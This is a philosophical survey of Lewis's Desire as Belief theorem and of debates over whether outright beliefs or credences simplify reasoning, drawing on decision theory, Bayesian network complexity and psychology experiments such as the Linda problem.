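Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that anti-Humeans could adopt a version of causal decision theory. Jeffrey's formula weights outcomes by how likely they are given that A is true. Causal decision theorists weight them by how likely A would be to bring them about. The two approaches differ in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either an opaque box alone or that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. Taking only the opaque box is good news, because it suggests that the million is there, but it doesn't put the million there. Lewis thought that we should use causal decision theory to decide what to choose and Jeffrey's formula to determine what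 is desirable. Byrne and Hájek object to separating choice from desirability in this way.

On a causal account, learning A can change how much you want A, so the first step of Lewis's argument fails. The causal account also gives an attractive description of Sydney. The council's approval wouldn't change how good the plan is, so Sydney can want it to degree 2/3, matching Sydney's credence that it is good.

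Williams argues that the problem returns on most formulations of causal decision theory. If someone is certain how outcomes depend causally on what happens, their causal weights are the same as the weights in Jeffrey's formula, so Lewis's proof applies. The argument needs a person who is certain what A would lead to but unsure whether A is good. If the causal hypotheses cover everything the person cares about, including goodness, it isn't clear that such a person could exist.

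Williams finds one formulation of decision theory on which Desire as Belief is consistent. It uses the probabilities of conditionals about what would happen if A were true, and interprets "A is good" as one of these conditionals. But Williams thinks following it would lead to terrible decisions. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you toss a coin a great many times, but sends you to hell if it lands heads every time. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time if you tossed it. Someone who followed this version of decision theory would then ignore the risk of hell and play for the extra sweet.

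Stefánsson and Bradley argue against the premise that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged, which they call *Invariance*. On the standard interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A is how welcome the news of A would be, and news you already have is worth nothing. Suppose a job offer is worth 1 to you and no offer is worth 0. If you think you have a 50% chance of an offer, your expected value is 0.5, and news of the offer raises it by 0.5. At 90%, the news raises it by only 0.1, and once you are certain, it adds nothing.

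Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a complete description of how things might be includes what would be good in that case, so our present opinions about value don't affect how we rate it. He asked how good it would be if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer terrible pain forever, and answered that it would be good. He gave the case negligible credence, but thought that this was separate from how good it would be. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that his argument requires descriptions that include a clause about whether it would be good if that very description were true. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are propositions like that.

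This is a fair criticism of Lewis's argument, but the theorem doesn't depend on it. We can give each complete possibility a fixed value and let the value of the status quo rise and fall as we learn things, as Russell and Hawthorne do. Invariance then holds. But Russell and Hawthorne also have a result that counts against using this fixed scale, rather than the other one, to measure wanting. It seems obvious that if you learn that A is better than B, you should want A more than B. Suppose, though, that you already know you will get both a million dollars and a pleasant lunch. On the fixed scale, each is exactly as desirable as how things are, so they are equally desirable. To keep the obvious principle on this scale, you would have to say that the two can't both happen if one is better than the other. Most Humeans would accept the principle if "better" means better by your own standards, so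 the scale seems to be at fault here rather than the anti-Humean view.

Dropping Invariance doesn't by itself rescue Desire as Belief. Stefánsson and Bradley think the case of Ann and Bob refutes the simple version even without Invariance. To make a version with degrees of goodness consistent with Jeffrey's theory, they let the contents of claims about goodness change as a person learns things, much as Hájek and Pettit do. They argue that an objectivist can accept this because the changes come from the way we measure desirability, and the ranking of worlds by goodness can stay fixed.

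### What a person could learn

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the conflict to three claims that can't all be true:

- The desire for a proposition always equals the belief that it is desirable.
- Learning that a proposition is true never changes the desire for it.
- A proposition and the claim that it is desirable are sometimes correlated, either now or after some admissible piece of evidence.

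Humeans can give up the first assumption. Bradley and List show that someone who gives up the third can keep the other two. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and set the credence in the pair equal to the credence in the factual state multiplied by the credence in the evaluative state. This makes facts and values independent, and they stay so as long as the person learns only facts. "A, or A is good" mixes facts and values, so it isn't admissible evidence.

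This restriction is a drawback because learning facts often changes our minds about what is good. If Sydney learned that the bypass would flood fifty homes, Sydney should become less confident that approving it would be good. On Bradley and List's construction, a purely factual discovery can't have this effect on a purely evaluative belief. They acknowledge that the least objectionable version of their thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which would already include the flooding. But most desires are about things like bypasses and beer, for which the equality could still fail.

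Bradley and List would give up the second claim where facts and values are correlated. In their decathlon example, if you are bad at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, you may hope that athletic ability depends mainly on jumping. If you then learn that you will run a fast 100 metres, you may hope the opposite. This change in your evaluation is unsurprising when you connect what is likely to be true with what is good.

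Williams also thinks this is the best place to resist the proof, but for a different reason. We can agree that people should conditionalize on whatever they learn and still deny that they could learn every proposition by itself. Perhaps nobody can learn a fact and leave all their views about what is good unchanged. An anti-Humean could then treat the link between desire and belief as a further constraint on how a rational person responds to evidence. This is promising, but the anti-Humean still needs a rule for what Sydney should believe after hearing about the council, because otherwise the reply blocks the proof only by leaving that case undescribed.

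Byrne and Hájek make two other, more general suggestions. One is that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. That is true of exact equality, since nobody's desires have exact strengths, but the gap between 0.50 and 0.91 doesn't come from excessive precision, and Sydney can reach it with ordinary reasoning. The other is that decision theory can't express the anti-Humean view at all. This would make the theorem irrelevant, but anti-Humeans would also be unable to use decision theory to state or defend their view.

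### Where the two proofs meet

Campbell argues that Lewis's proof is unsound because the table misrepresents what "A is good" means. Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It is trivially true that it would be good for something good to happen, so a rational person's credence in "H is good" is 1, and their credence in "not-H is good" is 0. By Desire as Belief, H has a desirability of 1 and its negation has a desirability of 0. Jeffrey's formula then implies that the desirability of any proposition A is the credence that something good happens, given A. Applying Desire as Belief once more,

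c(A is good) = c(H | A).

Campbell concludes that our credence that A is good is really conditional on A. Learning A therefore can't change it, which guarantees the independence that Lewis thought unstable.

Campbell's derivation seems to make things worse for Desire as Belief. Lewis's thesis requires "A is good" to be a proposition, and any two propositions divide the possibilities into at most four rows. Campbell shows that every rational person's credence in this proposition must equal their credence in H given A. The proof about the die rules out such a proposition, except in trivial cases. Campbell recognises that Lewis could reply this way, but answers that this would be a different argument and that the result about conditionals is controversial. Both points are true, but Desire as Belief still depends on one of the escapes from the first proof.

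Even if none of those escapes works, it is not clear that Lewis's theorem supports Humeanism. Hájek and Pettit take Humeans to deny that rationality ever requires a desire to accompany a belief, and on that definition Desire as Belief is an anti-Humean thesis. Stefánsson and Bradley follow Michael Smith, a Humean who allows that some beliefs may rationally require certain desires and insists only that people can have the beliefs without the desires. A Humean like Smith could have accepted Desire as Belief as a norm, so refuting it does not help his case. For Smith, the question is whether you could have had the same belief about Meane, however irrationally, and felt no inclination to vote for Meane. Lewis's theorem doesn't answer that question, because it concerns only people who are rational.

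## Testing whether outright belief makes reasoning easier

Lewis's theorem concerns people whose reasoning has no limits. Some philosophers instead use the limits on real people's reasoning to explain why they have outright beliefs at all. Jeffrey was content to do without the ordinary notion of belief, but he allowed that "maybe there is more there, of value" and asked someone to show him. His challenge is hardest for dualists, who think belief and credence are distinct attitudes. If Sydney's credences already respond to evidence and guide Sydney's actions, it is unclear what a second attitude would add.

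The most popular answer is that outright belief lets limited thinkers ignore small chances of error. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) describes Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has an even chance of missing his stop, in which case he will owe a $5 fine. The Broadway train would cost him 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

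Renzo has ignored the chance that a mugger will rob him, that the fare has gone up, and that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him buy another. Suppose he includes the scanner failure and gives it a chance of 1 in 10,000. He now has four cases to consider instead of two, and the average costs become $4.5002 and $3.0003. Each further yes-or-no doubt doubles the number of cases, so ten doubts in total would give him 2,048, too many to work through before the shop closes.

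A person can't begin by calculating which doubts are safe to ignore, because that calculation would raise doubts of its own. Ross and Schroeder infer that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and that believing something consists at least partly in having such a disposition. The disposition has to give way when a mistake would be serious. If a friend has told Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, she will hand it to most guests without considering that the friend might be wrong. She will hesitate if the guest has a fatal peanut allergy and one of the other sandwiches is peanut butter.

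On this account, a high credence isn't enough for belief. When Renzo does the longer calculation, he still chooses the train that would be best if the scanner worked, but he doesn't treat it as true that the scanner will work.

### Holton's stronger claim

Richard Holton thinks that minds like ours could not cope with working in credences, and that we don't form them. He compares belief with intention. A family that agrees each morning on who will collect the children can plan the rest of the day around that, and has far less to keep track of than one that keeps every option open and renegotiates by phone. Similarly, someone who worked in credences would have to remember how likely each thing was, including everything they didn't believe, and how likely it would be given each of the others. Even thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers.

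Holton grants that people are often unsure. They then have what he calls *partial beliefs*: they treat both a claim and its negation as live possibilities and plan for both. These states need not have numerical strengths, or even an order. When people do think about numerical probabilities, he takes the numbers to be part of what they believe, as the belief-first view does. He cites a study in which doctors had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer. Fewer than one in ten succeeded when given conditional probabilities, compared with about half when given numbers of women instead. Holton argues that if conditional probabilities were strengths of attitude, the first version should have been easier, because it supplies the quantities that Bayes' theorem needs.

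The argument about storage shows only that nobody keeps a separate number for every combination of answers. Staffel makes this reply in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* to Gilbert Harman, who also rejected reasoning with degrees of belief on such grounds. A person could store a few credences and estimate others when needed. The doctors' difficulty is better evidence, but it concerns explicit calculation. Someone who calculates badly might still be more confident of some things than of others.

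One of Holton's examples suggests as much. As rumours about Brutus accumulate, a friend stops confiding in him without giving up the belief that he is honourable. Holton says this is because the friend now has two live possibilities in mind. But after more rumours, the friend may trust Brutus even less with the same two possibilities in mind, and a natural explanation is that the friend's confidence has dropped further.

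### What it costs to ignore Los Angeles

Staffel accepts that people have credences and asks whether also having outright beliefs would save them work. Suppose you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you can't remember which city the match is in.

| City | Credence that the match is there | Credence in rain if it is |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
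| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The full calculation is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If you take it for granted that the match isn't in Los Angeles, then New York and Boston are equally likely, and you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8, which is slightly wrong but much easier to calculate.

Taking the average involves a change that is easy to overlook. Your credences in New York and Boston were 0.48 each, and you treated them as 0.50 each. Staffel calls this *pseudo-conditionalization*. If L is the proposition that one of the possibilities you are taking seriously is actual, your credence in any proposition A for present purposes is

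c_context(A) = c(A | L).

The formula is the same as for conditionalization, but you haven't learned L. You have only stopped considering the alternatives, and you can return to them later. John Harsanyi proposed this rule in 1985, and Clarke arrived at it independently as part of the view that belief is credence 1 in a context. The rule is attractive because the credences you reason with always obey the probability axioms and keep their old proportions.

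In the tennis example, the rescaling takes no effort because the two credences are equal. If they had been 0.60 and 0.36, you would have had to add them and divide by the total, 0.96. Ignoring Los Angeles saves one multiplication and one addition, so the number of steps would have stayed the same. Ignoring a possibility saves more steps when it has many branches of its own, but then there may also be many more credences to rescale.

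Since the two rules use the same formula, pseudo-conditionalization is as hard as conditionalization in general. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that working out probabilities from a compact description of how claims depend on one another is *NP-hard*. Nearly all computer scientists think that no method can solve every problem of this kind in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Staffel uses this to raise a puzzle about four claims:

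1. People have outright beliefs as well as credences because outright beliefs simplify reasoning.
2. People reason with mixtures of the two, and what they take for granted changes with the context.
3. Pseudo-conditionalization on background credences determines the beliefs and credences they use in each context.
4. Pseudo-conditionalization is too demanding for people to carry out.

The claims are consistent, but together they imply that using outright beliefs to save effort itself takes enormous effort. Staffel rejects the third claim. She does not think it can be saved by supposing that fast, unconscious processes do the rescaling and leave only the simplified problem for deliberate thought. She argues that people's automatic judgements also match conditionalization only roughly, so there is no reason to expect these processes to carry out an equivalent rule exactly.

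The third claim could instead be an ideal that people ought to approach, like having coherent credences. Staffel thinks this fails too, because a norm for using a tool can't defeat the tool's purpose. If a university provided bicycles so that students could cross the campus faster, it would be pointless to forbid riding above walking pace. This seems right if the main purpose of outright belief is to simplify reasoning. A thinker who could pseudo-conditionalize without effort could probably reason with the full set of credences too, and would have little use for the simplification. But the argument doesn't give people a reason to reject the ideal if they think belief has another purpose, such as supporting moral judgement or constituting knowledge.

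The argument is also a problem for Leitgeb, who says that beliefs simplify reasoning but holds them to demanding standards of consistency and stability. Staffel leaves open how Leitgeb should respond.

### The incoherence that shortcuts leave behind

If people don't rescale, their credences within a single piece of reasoning will break the axioms. Staffel gives an example with two propositions, A and B. The last column shows someone who starts treating A as true but leaves the other still-open credences unchanged.

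| Proposition | Background credence | Pseudo-conditionalizing on A | Treating A as true without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.86 |
| A and not B | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| B and not A | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, A has credence 1, but the credences in "A and B" and "A and not B", the only two ways for A to be true, add up to 0.96. A bookmaker could sell this person a $1 ticket on A for $1, and buy from them a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 86 cents and another on "A and not B" for 10 cents. The payouts would cancel whatever happened, so the person would lose 4 cents.

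Staffel argues that leaving out the rescaling may be worth the loss of accuracy. If people only take for granted what they already think very likely, their credences become only slightly incoherent, and so only slightly less accurate. Sometimes leaving it out even improves accuracy. If you ignore Los Angeles but leave the other two cities at 0.48 each, your credence in rain comes to 0.768, which is closer to the full answer of 0.772 than the rescaled answer of 0.8 is. This is luck, because it depends on rain being unlikely in Los Angeles. If the chance of rain there were 0.9, the full answer would be 0.804, and rescaling would be more accurate.

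The reassurance is weaker when people take many things for granted at once, because small doubts add up, as with the historian's 300 claims. Rescaling doesn't help, because it also requires treating all the claims as certain. Staffel notes that people tend to pay attention to small risks when the stakes are high, as when they decide whether to buy travel insurance. This protects them from some of the worst mistakes, but only if they notice what is at stake.

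Memory could be another source of incoherence. Aaron Norby suggests that people call up a few possibilities and assign credences to those, rather than keeping a stable set of credences. Suppose you would give five cities credences of 0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20 if you thought of them all. Weisberg's evidence about recall suggests that your confidence in each city might depend only on how easily it comes to mind. If so, and the first two don't occur to you, your credences in the other three will add up to 0.90. Staffel presents this as a possibility that experiments would have to test.

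### Do credences simplify too?

Dinges (2021), in *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do*, argues that the popular answer to Jeffrey fails because credences simplify reasoning at least as well as beliefs do. Its defenders say that believing something disposes a person to treat it as true. Dinges holds that a high credence does the same, even short of certainty. Your credence of 0.96 that the match isn't in Los Angeles could then lead you to ignore Los Angeles with no outright belief in between.

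Ross and Schroeder imagine an exception, Quirin, who treats claims as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but takes care to allow for error when it is higher and still short of 1. They use him to show that no credence threshold can amount to a disposition to treat something as true. But Dinges needs only a claim about how high credences work in people, and nobody is much like Quirin.

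Palmira argues in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* that a disposition doesn't explain why an attitude simplifies reasoning. Suppose a logician believes that a certain formula is not a tautology, and assumes that it is one in order to derive a contradiction. During the proof, the assumption rules out the possibility that the formula isn't a tautology, even though the logician's belief is a disposition to treat it as *not* being one. If both attitudes bring dispositions, that doesn't explain why the assumption, rather than the belief, simplifies the proof. Palmira's explanation is that the assumption represents the claim as true in that piece of reasoning. Beliefs, assumptions and imagination can all represent claims as true, each for its own purpose, but on this view credences can't, so they don't simplify reasoning.

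This explains what was missing from Dinges's proposal, since a credence of 0.96 includes the 0.04 that you are supposed to be ignoring. But it weakens the case for belief in particular. Jeffrey could accept that people need to represent some claims as true, but say that temporary assumptions are enough. The best reply to him is that assumptions are voluntary. Renzo didn't decide to assume that nobody would mug him, and Staffel points out that people usually take such things for granted automatically. This automatic state could be an outright belief, or just something that a high credence makes people do. Which it is depends on how the mind works, and calling it a representation doesn't settle the question.

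### Beliefs about what bears on what

Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, keeps pseudo-conditionalization and offers a computationally tractable version of it. This version depends on outright beliefs about which propositions influence the probability of which others, such as the belief that the buses have no bearing on whether there is beer.

Computer scientists have a standard way to represent such influences, the *belief network*, which Pearl describes in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*. Each point in the network stands for a proposition or variable, an arrow from one point to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and conditional probabilities give the strength of the dependence. Kinney introduces Pearl's work in *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning* by noting that people who see clouds effortlessly become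 more confident of rain, whereas conditionalization applies to a probability distribution over every combination of the things they have opinions about. For ten yes-or-no propositions that could depend on one another in any way, the distribution would need 1,023 separate numbers, but 19 would be enough if each proposition depended directly on at most one other.

Fewer arrows can also mean less calculation. Suppose Sydney will have a beer at home tonight only by catching the train and finding beer in the fridge. The network has these links:

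- A late bus makes Sydney less likely to catch the train.
- A late bus makes the flatmate, who uses the same route, slightly less likely to have gone shopping.
- Shopping makes it more likely that there is beer.
- Catching the train and there being beer together settle whether Sydney has a drink.

The bus affects the drink by two routes, so Sydney can't work out the chances of the train and the beer separately and multiply them. Sydney has to do the calculation once supposing that the bus is late and again supposing that it is on time. Let the credence that the bus is late be 0.58. If it is late, Sydney's credence in catching the train is 0.46/0.58, and the credence in beer is 0.490. If it is on time, these are 1 and 0.514. The credence in having a drink is then

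0.46 × 0.490 + 0.42 × 0.514 = 0.441.

Now suppose Sydney takes it for granted that the bus has no bearing on the shopping, so the bus affects the answer by only one route. Sydney's overall credence is 0.88 in catching the train and 0.50 in beer, which gives 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44. This takes one multiplication instead of two rounds of calculation, and the answer is off by about 0.001. In a larger network, ten separate matters like the bus might each affect the answer by two routes. The full calculation would then need a round for every combination of them, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rounds. Dropping one weak link for each matter would reduce that to a single round.

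Better methods exist, but tangled networks are hard for them too. *Treewidth* measures roughly how many propositions a method has to consider together. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) credits the discovery of its importance to Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's work in 1988. The number of steps standard methods need grows exponentially with treewidth, but for a fixed treewidth it grows much more slowly with the size of the network. *Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependencies* (2013) shows how removing a link can split a cluster of propositions into smaller ones.

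Dropping a link can make other answers inexact. *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion* (2012) describes a method that replaces the proposition at the start of the link with an unconnected stand-in that has the same probability. Sydney's shopping would then depend on an imaginary bus with a 0.58 chance of being late. If Sydney learned that the real bus was late, their credence in beer would stay at 0.50 when it should fall to 0.49.

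Kinney answers Staffel's puzzle by denying that pseudo-conditionalization has to take as much effort as exact updating. This raises the question of how people find out which links are weak enough to ignore. If they had to calculate the effect of each link first, Ross and Schroeder's regress would return. But people could learn once that buses have little to do with beer and rely on that for years, so the effort of learning it could be small compared with the effort it saves.

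It is less clear that the proposal answers Jeffrey, who was asking about ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is beer. Ordinary beliefs can also break up a network. If Sydney treats it as settled that the bus is on time, only one round of calculation remains. But if Sydney takes it for granted that there will be a drink tonight, pseudo-conditionalization requires working backwards, which lowers the credence that the bus is late from 0.58 to about 0.51. Beliefs about influence would limit how far such changes had to spread. They would then explain how people can hold ordinary beliefs without too much calculation, but most of the reduction in calculation might come from the beliefs about influence.

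### From "too costly" to "not how people do it"

Cooper's theorem is about a class of problems and how the work grows with their size. It leaves open how hard any particular problem is. Staffel says so herself, and notes that the hard cases are networks with many loops and many unsettled claims. To get from the theorem to a conclusion about people, we need an argument like this:

1. Exact pseudo-conditionalization takes an unmanageable number of steps on large, tangled networks.
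2. People's credences form networks like that, and their reasoning draws on much of the network at once.
3. Human minds can't carry out that many steps in the time they take to reason.
4. So people don't pseudo-conditionalize exactly.

The mathematics supports only the first premise, and even that depends on the unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution. The second premise is an empirical claim, and Kinney's model gives us a reason to question it, because people who ignore weak links may never face the hard cases. The third is plausible for any physical device, but we can't say how large a network would be too large without knowing roughly how much time is available and how the mind calculates.

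People's mistakes in small problems don't fill this gap. The mammogram problem involves only two propositions, and a pocket calculator can solve it in a few steps. The doctors' wrong answers are evidence that people often don't use Bayes' theorem, but Cooper's result, which concerns exponential growth in the number of steps, can't explain them.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that Bayesian models of the mind can remain intractable even if people only approximate the correct answers. If people approximate them well, as Staffel thinks they often do, the problems they face probably have some helpful structure, which might also make exact updating easier than the general theorem suggests.

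Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people use some less demanding procedure. That procedure might involve outright beliefs, but it might instead involve credences over a simplified network or a few samples from memory. To show that outright beliefs save the effort, we would have to compare the total effort each procedure takes, including the effort of deciding what to take for granted. To show that saving effort is the purpose of belief, we would also need a reason to think that people have beliefs because they save effort, since fingers make counting easier without that being why people have them.

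## Comparing the models with experiments on people

If people have credences, their choices and predictions should shift gradually as something comes to seem more likely. If they have outright beliefs, they should sometimes ignore the chance that an uncertain claim is false. Someone with both could respond in either way to the same claim at different times. If people had neither, we might expect their answers to change with the wording of the question and to have little connection with their choices.

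Psychologists can't observe a credence directly. They can ask people to report how confident they are, or record the credence's effects on people's choices and inferences. They can also study how people attribute confidence to others, but this is evidence about our concept of credence. Jackson suggests comparing reports with effects by asking people for their credences and then offering them real bets on the same claims.

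### Linda and the die

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

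Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each answer resembled the description. Others have suggested that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case their reports don't show that their credences are incoherent.

This can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results, which concerned a choice. Students were offered $25 if the sequence they picked turned up in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one would also have won whenever the longer one did.

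Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, replies that poor answers to explicit probability problems don't show that people never reason probabilistically, just as bad marks in a logic class don't show that a student never reasons deductively. This is a fair reply for unconscious processes such as those in perception. It gives less support to the claim that ordinary confidence is coherent, since we would expect people to use ordinary confidence when they bet on a die.

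### Probability theory plus noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2014 that incoherent answers can come from a coherent system. On their account, you judge how likely rain is by recalling a sample of days and counting the rainy ones, but you misread each day with a small probability d. If a proportion p of the days were rainy, your estimate will on average be

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

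With d at 0.1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. Suppose 60% of the days you remember were cold, 50% were rainy, 40% were both and 70% were at least one of the two. Your average estimates will be 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.66. For "cold but not rainy" (20%) and "rainy but not cold" (10%), they will be 0.26 and 0.18. The axioms require each combination in this table to equal zero:

| Combination of estimates | In the example | In general |
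|---|---|---|
| cold + rainy − both − either | 0.58 + 0.50 − 0.42 − 0.66 = 0 | 0 |
| both + cold only − cold | 0.42 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.10 | d |
| both + cold only + rainy only − either | 0.42 + 0.26 + 0.18 − 0.66 = 0.20 | 2d |

Each estimate you add adds a d and each one you subtract removes one, so the noise cancels only in the top row. When Costello and Watts asked people about the weather and similar matters, the top combination averaged close to zero, although individual answers varied a lot. The combinations in which the noise doesn't cancel were reliably above zero.

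The account explains some conjunction fallacies easily. If nearly all rainy days are cold, "cold and rainy" is almost as probable as "rainy", and noise will reverse the order of the two estimates in nearly half of all cases. To explain an error rate like 85%, Costello and Watts allow judgements about conjunctions to be noisier. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.06 for "bank teller" and 0.05 for "feminist bank teller", with the noise rate d at 0.10 and 0.15 respectively. The average estimates are then 0.148 and 0.185, so most people could get the order wrong.

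With this addition, if judgements about "either" are as noisy as judgements about "both", the noise in the top row no longer cancels for every pair of events. For two events with probabilities of 0.05 each, the combination would average −0.09. It would still average zero over a set of pairs of events whose probabilities typically add up to 1, so the test should include rare events.

It is also unclear whether people's credences are the proportions in memory, which are coherent, or the noisy estimates of them, which are not. If a credence is what we are prepared to act on, as Ramsey thought, the estimates seem the better candidate. People who bet on their estimates can still suffer sure losses, so Costello and Watts may have explained why people's credences are incoherent rather than shown that they are coherent.

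### Other explanations of the same answers

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed in 2020 that people sensibly adjust their estimates for having few memories, rather than misreading the memories they have. Someone who recalls eight days, k of them rainy, might estimate the chance of rain as (k + 1)/10, because eight days are too few to justify an extreme answer. The average estimate is again 0.8p + 0.1. Both accounts imply that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. *Cognitive uncertainty* describes this pattern in many surveys on topics such as inflation and the stock market.

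Håkan Nilsson and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people average the probabilities of the parts. This would produce the fallacy, since the average of 0.05 and 0.90 is more than 0.05. If people give the less likely part 60% of the weight when judging "both" and 40% when judging "either", their two estimates add up to the sum of their estimates for the parts, and the top row of the table again comes to zero. A zero in that row therefore doesn't show that people are following probability theory.

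Another proposal is that people report how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Linda's description might lower the probability of "bank teller" from 0.05 to 0.03 and raise that of "feminist bank teller" from 0.01 to 0.02. Those credences are coherent, but the description supports only "feminist bank teller". Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo tested this proposal in 2013 by describing a person with a degree in violin performance. People were more likely to rank "expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" above "expert mountaineer" than to rank "expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella" above it. Owning an umbrella is at least as probable as giving music lessons, but the degree is no evidence for it. This result is a problem for any account in which only the probabilities of the parts matter, including the simple noise account.

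### Ignoring the less likely possibility

Suppose you are 70% confident that a furry animal is a rabbit and 30% confident that it is a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that it will hop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566. Someone who ignores the possibility that it is a skunk will say 0.8.

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found this kind of neglect in 1994. They showed people drawings by several children and asked who had probably drawn a new triangle. Nearly everyone chose Bob, who had drawn three of the five earlier triangles, and they were about 60% confident. But when participants predicted the triangle's colour, they used only the colours in Bob's drawings.

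Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, looked for the same neglect in reasoning about causes. In one story, a lake has lost two species. One kind of snail could explain both losses, or two other kinds could explain one each. People estimated the chance that bacteria would also grow, an effect that each explanation "occasionally" or "usually" produces. Two later experiments left out the lost species and instead gave people the chance that each cause was present, about 65% for one and about 35% for the other. Each experiment recruited about 120 people online. The table gives average estimates, out of 100, from those who consistently rated the expected cause at least as likely as the other.

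| What people did or were told | Both causes "occasionally" | Likelier cause "usually" | Less likely cause "usually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an explanation (78 people) | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| Rated both explanations (72) | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| Read the chances of each cause (91) | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Read those chances, with "occasionally" as 20% and "usually" as 80% (72) | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

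In the top three rows, strengthening the less likely cause didn't raise the estimates at all, even in the second row, where people had just rated that cause as about 34% likely. They took it into account only when they had every number, and even then not enough. With chances of 65% and 35%, the correct answers in the bottom row would be 20, 59 and 41, so strengthening the less likely cause should have added 21 points, but it added only about 14.

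The neglect is harder to measure than the table suggests. In the third row, strengthening the more likely cause added only 5.5 points, so we should expect strengthening the other cause to add no more than about 3. Johnson and colleagues therefore used each person's other answers to work out how far that person's estimate should have moved. The average shortfall was 5.8 points in the second experiment, which is weak evidence of neglect, and 9.0 points in the third, which is much stronger evidence. In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil later reported the same kind of reasoning across eight studies.

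People in these experiments reported 34%, but the estimate they inferred about bacteria was not what it should have been if a credence of 0.34 were guiding the inference.

Ballarini (*Noûs*, 2026) concludes that credences play no part in active (deliberate) reasoning, and that people reasoning this way about uncertain matters use beliefs about probabilities instead. This accounts for the contrast between the top three rows and the bottom one. A belief that there is a 34% chance of a certain cause is a premise, and people can hold a premise without using it. When the experimenters supply all the other premises, people can more easily see how to combine them. Ballarini borrows the belief-first idea that the number can be part of what someone believes, but the resulting view is a kind of dualism because it doesn't identify credences with such beliefs.

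The same results could mean that people form an outright belief in the likelier explanation and reason from that. This differs from the simplification account, which Staffel and others discuss, on which people ignore *small* chances of error. Ignoring a one-in-three chance also saves effort, but that hardly seems to justify the risk of error. A defender of credences could also say that people have them but forget to consult them. To answer this, Ballarini needs to claim that deliberate reasoning doesn't work with a state it bypasses so often.

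People do better when they have to act. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* found in experiments that people choosing what to do about an object of uncertain category often took several categories into account. It warns against treating this as proof of accuracy, because of how people behaved when one category was at least 90% likely and the best choice depended only on that category. Still, the result fits a division in which credences guide choices and beliefs serve as premises, and Ballarini's conclusion is only about reasoning.

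### Evidence for two attitudes

Jonathan Weisberg's *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) draws on a wider range of psychology to argue that neither outright belief nor credence is more fundamental. According to Jackson, he surveys work on three subjects:

- judgement and decision-making
- cognitive closure, which is what happens when people stop inquiring and settle on an answer
- memory and metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

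In each, he finds that people treat a proposition as simply true in some contexts and as more or less probable in others. He thinks the two attitudes work together. For example, you might answer a quiz question from memory and then, when someone asks how sure you are, say 80%.

Most of this evidence concerns what people do with a claim, so it bears on the state itself. But switching between contexts isn't enough to establish dualism. Clarke identifies belief with credence 1 in a context, and would say that your credence was 1 while you were answering and fell to 0.8 when the question about confidence made you consider that you might be wrong. To decide between the two views, we would need signs that you kept an intermediate credence *while* treating the answer as settled, such as hesitation that varied with how sure you later said you were.

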